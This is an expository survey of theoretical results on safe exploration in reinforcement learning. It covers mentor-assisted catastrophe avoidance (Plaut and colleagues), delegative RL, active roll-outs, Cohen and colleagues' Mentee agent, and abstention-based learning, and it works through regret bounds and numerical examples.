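Having a mentor doesn't solve the problem by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove this in a model with $T$ rounds. In each round the agent sees an input $x_t$, such as an X-ray, and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Let $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ be the probability that the action avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent never observes this number. Its chance of getting through all $T$ rounds is the product of the $\mu_t$, and its regret is the gap between the mentor's chance and its own:

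$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy.

The usual "no regret" standard is too weak here, because it only requires the average loss per round to go to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. An agent whose risk of catastrophe is $1/\sqrt{T}$ in each round meets that standard, but in a run of a million rounds it takes a 0.001 risk a million times and is practically certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero as $T$ grows. An agent set up for a longer run uses stricter settings, so its total risk over that run is smaller, though the risk need not fall as the run goes on.

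The agent should also become self-sufficient, asking the mentor for help on a shrinking share of rounds. In general, it can't do this and still reliably avoid catastrophe. For any agent whose share of rounds spent asking goes to zero, the worst-case regret tends to 1, so in the worst case the agent almost surely causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing the right action in one section reveals nothing about any other. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It must guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong there about half the time, on roughly 450,000 rounds. Let $L$ be the limit on how fast the risk can change with the input.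 If $L = 1$, a wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but after 450,000 wrong actions the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of having avoided catastrophe.

The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. If there were as many sections as rounds, each wrong action would be so mild that the agent would survive with probability at least $e^{-L/2}$, or about 61% if $L = 1$.

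The inputs in this proof are random and evenly spread, and the result holds even if the agent knows $L$ and every input in advance. The agent fails because the mentor's policy can switch between the two actions thousands of times, in a pattern that nobody could infer from a limited number of answers.

### Mentors whose policy can be learned

We can avoid the impossibility result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues use two standard measures of simplicity. One is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in a class can produce every possible combination of two actions. For example, policies of the form "operate if the spot is wider than $c$ millimetres" can give either answer on one spot. On two spots, none of them would operate on the smaller and leave the larger, so the VC dimension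 is 1. In the impossibility proof, the dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

The Littlestone dimension of a policy class is the number of mistakes an adversary who chooses each input can force on the best possible learner, when some policy in the class is always right. It is infinite for the cut-off policies, because the adversary can keep choosing a point from the range still in doubt and make the learner wrong every time.

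The positive theorem covers classes with a finite Littlestone dimension, whatever the inputs. It also covers classes with a finite VC dimension if the inputs are smooth, which means that no group of inputs is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under some fixed reference distribution. Smoothness prevents the adversary from choosing inputs only from the exact range in doubt. These are the same conditions under which ordinary online learning works when no mistake is catastrophic.

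The agent also needs a reason to believe that advice from one situation is useful in another. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalization. For any two states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

Both terms measure safety in the same state $s$, one for the action the mentor would take in $s$ and the other for the action the mentor would take in $s'$. Suppose the mentor once told a rover to brake on a slope of 12 degrees, and the rover is now on a slope of 12.5 degrees. If $L$ is 0.02 per degree, braking is at most 0.01 riskier than whatever the mentor would do now.

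Without this assumption, a single wrong action could mean certain death, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension. Local generalization alone isn't enough either, since the example with 10,000 sections satisfies it. The guarantee needs both local generalization and a learnable policy.

### Ask when nothing similar has come up

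Plaut and colleagues published an improved version of the algorithm in 2025. It keeps a list of unfamiliar situations in which it asked for help, with the mentor's answers. On each step it does the following:

1. It proposes an action by a weighted vote among the policies the mentor might have. The weights depend on how well each policy has predicted the mentor's answers so far.
2. It searches the list for a situation within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the present one in which the mentor took the proposed action.
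3. If there is none, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and adds the case to the list.
4. If there is one, it takes the proposed action.
5. Whether or not the situation is familiar, it updates the weights with a small probability $k/T$, and asks the mentor for this purpose if it hasn't already done so.

The agent can act differently from the mentor in step 4, but the mentor has taken the same action within distance $\varepsilon$, so local generalization limits the extra risk from each such mistake to $L\varepsilon$. The total extra risk is therefore at most the number of mistakes times $L\varepsilon$. If the weighted vote got feedback on every step, it would make about $\log T$ mistakes. With feedback on $k$ of the $T$ steps, it makes up to about $T/k$ times as many.

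Plaut and colleagues set $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$, where the state has $n$ dimensions. If we ignore constants and logarithms, this gives $T^{1/(2n+2)}$ mistakes and a total extra risk of $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The table shows the results for a million steps.

| Dimensions of the state | Questions to the mentor | Distance that counts as familiar | Mistakes | Extra risk of catastrophe |
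|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.001 | 32 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 316,000 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 534,000 | 0.28 | 2 | 0.53 |

This guarantee is useful in one dimension. In ten, the agent asks on more than half of all steps, and the theorem's bound on the extra risk is still above one half. Lowering that bound to 0.03 would take a run of $10^{33}$ steps. The guarantee weakens because cases must lie close together to be informative, and the number needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimensions.

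These settings are convenient for every $n$ but not always the best. In the general form of the theorem, the user can choose $k$ and $\varepsilon$ separately, and the number of questions is about $k + 1/\varepsilon^n$. In one dimension, reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.00003 would double the number of questions to about 63,000 and cut the extra risk from 0.03 to 0.001. In ten dimensions, doubling the number of questions this way would lower the extra risk only from 0.53 to 0.50.

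Unlike SafeOpt, the algorithm doesn't require $L$, so a wrong estimate of it can't affect the algorithm's decisions. But the actual risk is still proportional to $L$, so a user who doesn't know $L$ can't tell whether the extra risk in one dimension is 0.03 or 0.3.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only has to avoid catastrophe could be very safe and achieve nothing. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent can also earn high reward in an MDP with traps and no resets while it asks for help less and less. The 2025 paper proves that it can, in three reductions. Each one shows that an algorithm for an easier problem also yields one for a harder problem:

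- A learner that sees the right answer after every step becomes one that sees it only on randomly chosen steps. It makes more mistakes, as described above.
- With the rule "ask if nothing similar has come up", that learner becomes one that avoids catastrophe.
- Any learner with this guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in a multichain MDP. The algorithm doesn't change.

The last reduction works because the agent never observes $\mu_t$, so its behaviour can't depend on $\mu_t$. The guarantee therefore holds simultaneously for every $\mu_t$ that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose a $\mu_t$ that describes the probability of moving into a given set of states. Small total regret then means that the agent ends up in any such set with nearly the same probability as the mentor.

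The regret can be split into two parts by imagining that the mentor takes over in the states the agent has reached. The first part is how much worse those states are than the mentor's own, and the second is how much worse the agent acts in them. The first part is at most $T$, the number of steps, times the regret for avoiding catastrophe, because an agent that steps into a trap can lose all the reward still to come. With an extra 0.03 risk of catastrophe over a million steps, the agent loses up to about 30,000 points of a possible million from this part.

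The final theorem says that

$$\text{Regret}(T) \in O\!\left(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\Big(d\log T + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}\Big)\right), \qquad \text{Questions}(T) \in O\!\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\Big(d + \tfrac{1}{\sigma} + \mathbb{E}[\text{diam}^n]\Big)\right),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the policy class and diam is the greatest distance between any two states that the agent visits. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, it takes the place of $d$, and the terms with $\sigma$ disappear. Both quantities grow more slowly than $T$, so the loss per step and the share of steps with a question both go to zero. The regret compares the agent with a mentor who sets out from the same initial state, so a fall into a trap counts in full.

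Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for multichain MDPs with infinitely many states. If there were finitely many states, an agent could eventually ask about every one, but in the real world it may never see exactly the same state twice. Local generalization now has to hold for the transition probabilities. In a given state, the action the mentor would take there and the action the mentor advised in a nearby state must lead to similar next states with similar probabilities.

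### Three other ways to use help

Earlier results require a simpler environment or give a weaker guarantee. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent can let an advisor act in its place at any step. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. The advisor must never take an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward, and must have some minimum chance, say 10%, of choosing an optimal action.

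The agent regularly samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it hasn't ruled out. If the advisor would never take that action under one of them, the action might lead into a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor.

This solves the "Heaven or Hell" problem if the advisor knows which door leads to Heaven. Under one hypothesis it is the left door, and under the other it is the right. The advisor would never open the door to Hell, and each door leads there under one of the hypotheses, so the agent delegates. The advisor may wait, since waiting does no lasting harm, but on each step it has at least a 10% chance of opening the correct door, so the agent delegates at most ten times on average.

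Kosoy's agent can do better than its advisor. If every action is safe, even an advisor who picks at random meets the guarantee's conditions, and the agent still learns to pick the best action. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the share of the achievable value that the agent loses shrinks like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, while the number of delegations grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. For a horizon of about 10,000 steps, these terms are 0.1 and 10, before other factors are included. The bound on the loss also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. For ten hypotheses this factor is about 32, so the horizon has to exceed a million steps before the bound falls below 100% of the achievable value.

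In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019) let the learner request roll-outs instead of an advisor's judgement. A roll-out is a sample of what would happen if the learner followed a policy it specifies, and an accurate simulator could supply one. In a large class of multichain MDPs, their algorithm's regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, and it requests only about $\log T$ steps of roll-outs. It also did better than R-MAX and UCRL in some small grid worlds. But the bounds also depend on how bad an irreversible action can be, and Plaut and colleagues point out that in the worst case this makes both the regret and the roll-outs grow in proportion to $T$.

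Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose after their theorem on destruction, works in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It has prior beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy. At each step it estimates how much it would learn if the mentor took over for a while, and the higher the estimate, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its beliefs.

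The handovers become rare because the agent has a limited amount to learn. If the prior contains 20 bits of uncertainty, the agent can expect to gain a full bit from the mentor on at most 20 occasions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of a handover goes to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

An approximate version of Mentee also ran on the grid where the three asymptotically optimal agents fell into traps. Its mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward than this mentor and the other three agents, and handed over about 7% of its steps to the mentor.

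Mentee's guarantee, like asymptotic optimality, depends only on how well the agent does from its current position, so Mentee could meet it even inside a trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that a poor generalization could destroy the agent while it is pursuing reward.

| Result | States | What the helper must be like | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Infinitely many, with a measure of distance | Fixed policy from a known, learnable class; advice carries over to nearby states | Nearly the mentor's reward from the initial state; share of steps with a question goes to zero |
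| Kosoy | Finitely many, with a finite list of hypotheses | Never enters a trap; sometimes takes an optimal action | Nearly the best possible reward from the initial state; few delegations |
| Maillard and colleagues | Finitely many | Can show how any policy the learner specifies would turn out | Regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ in a large class of MDPs; no useful bound in the worst case |
| Cohen and colleagues (Mentee) | Any computable environment | Any policy that Mentee considers possible; safe exploration needs a safe mentor | At least the mentor's reward from wherever the agent then is; handovers fade out |

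### How much depends on the mentor?

An agent that does nearly as well as its mentor inherits the mentor's risks. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through a million steps without one, and the theorem doesn't guarantee the agent better odds. Plaut and colleagues reply that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to drop the application. Their bound is still somewhat useful with a poor mentor, because it limits how much faster the agent can cause a catastrophe than the mentor would. Kosoy's theorem requires a stronger assumption, that the advisor never enters a trap.

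The mentor must also be available. At ten seconds per answer, the 32,000 questions in the one-dimensional case would take about 90 hours, and the 534,000 questions in the ten-dimensional case would take nearly 1,500 hours. Each answer has to arrive before the agent acts, which is realistic for a surgeon who can pause but not for a car in a skid.

Measuring similarity is at least as hard. Local generalization holds only if the description of the state includes whatever affects the risk. A spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer, provided their density and location are alike. If the description contains only the size, two very different spots can be at distance zero, and the agent won't ask for help. Plaut and colleagues argue that recognising an unfamiliar situation is easier than describing it completely. But their theorem assumes the agent measures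 distances perfectly, and they acknowledge that reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because preparing the list of candidate policies takes too much computation. Giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the outset could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

A mentor may not recognise unfamiliar danger either, and how much this matters depends on the mentor's role. Cohen and colleagues compare Mentee with methods in which the mentor watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions. They prefer blocking when the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, because it interferes least. But in a complex environment, they argue, a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and strange, without knowing that it is dangerous. For example, a pilot might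 never set five switches in some odd combination, yet have no idea that it would stop the engines. The pilot might therefore let an agent set the switches that way, but would not do so while at the controls.

This favours agents that copy the mentor closely. In the 2025 algorithm, the agent takes an action only if the mentor has taken it in the same or a similar situation, and Kosoy's agent takes only actions that the advisor might take. Neither would try the five switches or find a better procedure that no mentor uses. Mentee might find one because it can act on its own beliefs, but for the same reason, Cohen and colleagues can't guarantee its safety when it isn't exploring.

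### Declining to act

Not every agent can have a mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent might instead learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person may become more careful about food after serious food poisoning. *Learning When Not to Learn* develops a related idea for an agent that already has a policy for familiar inputs. In each round, the agent sees an input $x$ and either abstains or commits. If it abstains, it earns exactly 0 and learns nothing about what committing would have earned. If it commits, it follows the existing policy and earns at most 1, but there is no limit to what it can lose.

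The origin stands for a perfectly familiar input, where committing is profitable, and the distance $\|x\|$ from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. The reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The inputs are independent draws from one unknown distribution.

Two impossibility results show why caution is necessary and why it is sometimes not enough. Many bandit algorithms begin by trying every option once. Trying the option to commit even once has infinite expected loss if its reward is $1 - L\|x\|$ and distant inputs are common enough that the average of $\|x\|$ is infinite.

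Now suppose that every input lies at distance $T$, where $T$ is also the number of rounds. In a good world committing always earns 1, and in a bad world it always earns $1 - LT$. An agent that never commits loses $T$ points in the good world, while one that commits even once loses at least $LT - 1$ points in the bad world. The loss grows in proportion to $T$ whatever the agent does, so no algorithm can do substantially better than always abstaining.

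The proposed algorithm defines a trusted region around the origin with radius $\ln T$, and abstains everywhere outside it. It divides the region into small cubes with sides of length $w = T^{-1/(n+2)}$ and keeps the average reward $\hat\mu$ of its commitments in each cube. It stops committing in a cube for good once

$$\hat\mu + \gamma + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0,$$

where $\gamma$ is a margin for statistical error and the last term allows for differences within the cube. Suppose the two margins are 2 and 0.5. With an average of −3, the sum is −0.5 and the agent gives up on the cube. With an average of −2, the sum is 0.5 and it tries again.

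So the algorithm is cautious about distance, but it assumes every cube inside the region is worth trying until evidence shows otherwise. SafeOpt does the opposite and excludes an untested option until there is proof that it is safe. The trials are tolerable because the region is small. In a run of a million rounds the radius is about 14, so with $L = 1$ a single bad commitment loses about 14 points at most, apart from measurement noise, while abstaining throughout could forgo up to a million points.

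*Learning When Not to Learn* proves that, apart from a constant factor, the expected regret is at most

$$T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}\,(\ln T)^{n+1}\,(\sigma^2 + L) \;+\; p_{\text{out}}\,T,$$

where $\sigma^2$ now describes the measurement noise and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the probability that an input falls outside the trusted region. The last term is the price of abstaining there. If the probability of an input beyond distance $r$ is $1/r$, about 7% of inputs in a million rounds lie outside, and the agent may miss up to 72,000 points. For any fixed distribution this share goes to zero as $T$ grows, though sometimes very slowly.

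The other term also becomes useful only in long runs. If we ignore constants and assume one dimension, the bound is better than the loss from never committing only after about 25 million rounds.

The guarantee depends on abstaining being harmless at every moment. A system that reads X-rays can leave a difficult image to somebody else, but a surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation. Starting from a conservative policy, as SOOPER does, gives the system a sensible alternative to doing nothing, but somebody has to supply that policy and know that it is safe. The algorithm also needs to know $L$ and the noise level in advance, which is the same difficulty SafeOpt's user faces.

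The model also contains no trap. It is a bandit problem, so the agent keeps all its options in the next round even after a terrible loss. *Learning When Not to Learn* acknowledges that an error in this model is irreparable only for a given $T$. The agent can earn at most one point per round, so a loss of a million points ruins a run of a million rounds but is minor in a run of a billion. If a loss of 14 points stands for a broken robot, the algorithm may break many robots while it explores the trusted region.

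### An agent that decides to stop exploring

An agent may also refuse further risks because of its own beliefs. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The known action always earns half a point. The uncertain action either earns nothing before an unknown step $i$ and a full point from then on, or never earns anything. The agent's prior gives probability 1/2 to "never" and $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to each step $i$, so $i = 0$ has probability 1/4. Its discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a full point on every step is worth 1.

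At step 0, an agent that always takes the known action has a value of 0.5. If it tries the uncertain action once and returns to the known one after a failure, its expected value is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

so trying is worthwhile. Now suppose the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and earns nothing. This rules out every $i$ up to 100, and the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Even if the next attempt were certain to succeed in all the remaining cases, its value would be at most

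$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5. The agent therefore never tries again, however long it lives. By the same calculation, a failure at any step from 9 onward is enough to end its exploration.

The agent gives up asymptotic optimality. If the uncertain action starts to give a full point per step at step 150, the agent never finds out and keeps getting half a point. When it stopped trying that action, it assigned this case a probability of about 1 in 23,000. Cohen and colleagues consider the decision reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep trying everything. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

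The agent's restraint depends entirely on its prior, so it isn't a safety guarantee. In the example, a failed attempt loses half a point. Suppose instead that it destroys the agent, which then earns nothing forever. With the same prior, the chance that the uncertain action already yields a reward is always below 1/2, so the agent never tries it. But if the prior probability of "never" is 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the other cases share the remaining 0.6 in the same proportions, that chance exceeds 1/2 from step 5 onward. The gamble then has a higher expected value than half a point per step. The agent will eventually take it, even though it estimates at least a 40% chance that the attempt will destroy it.
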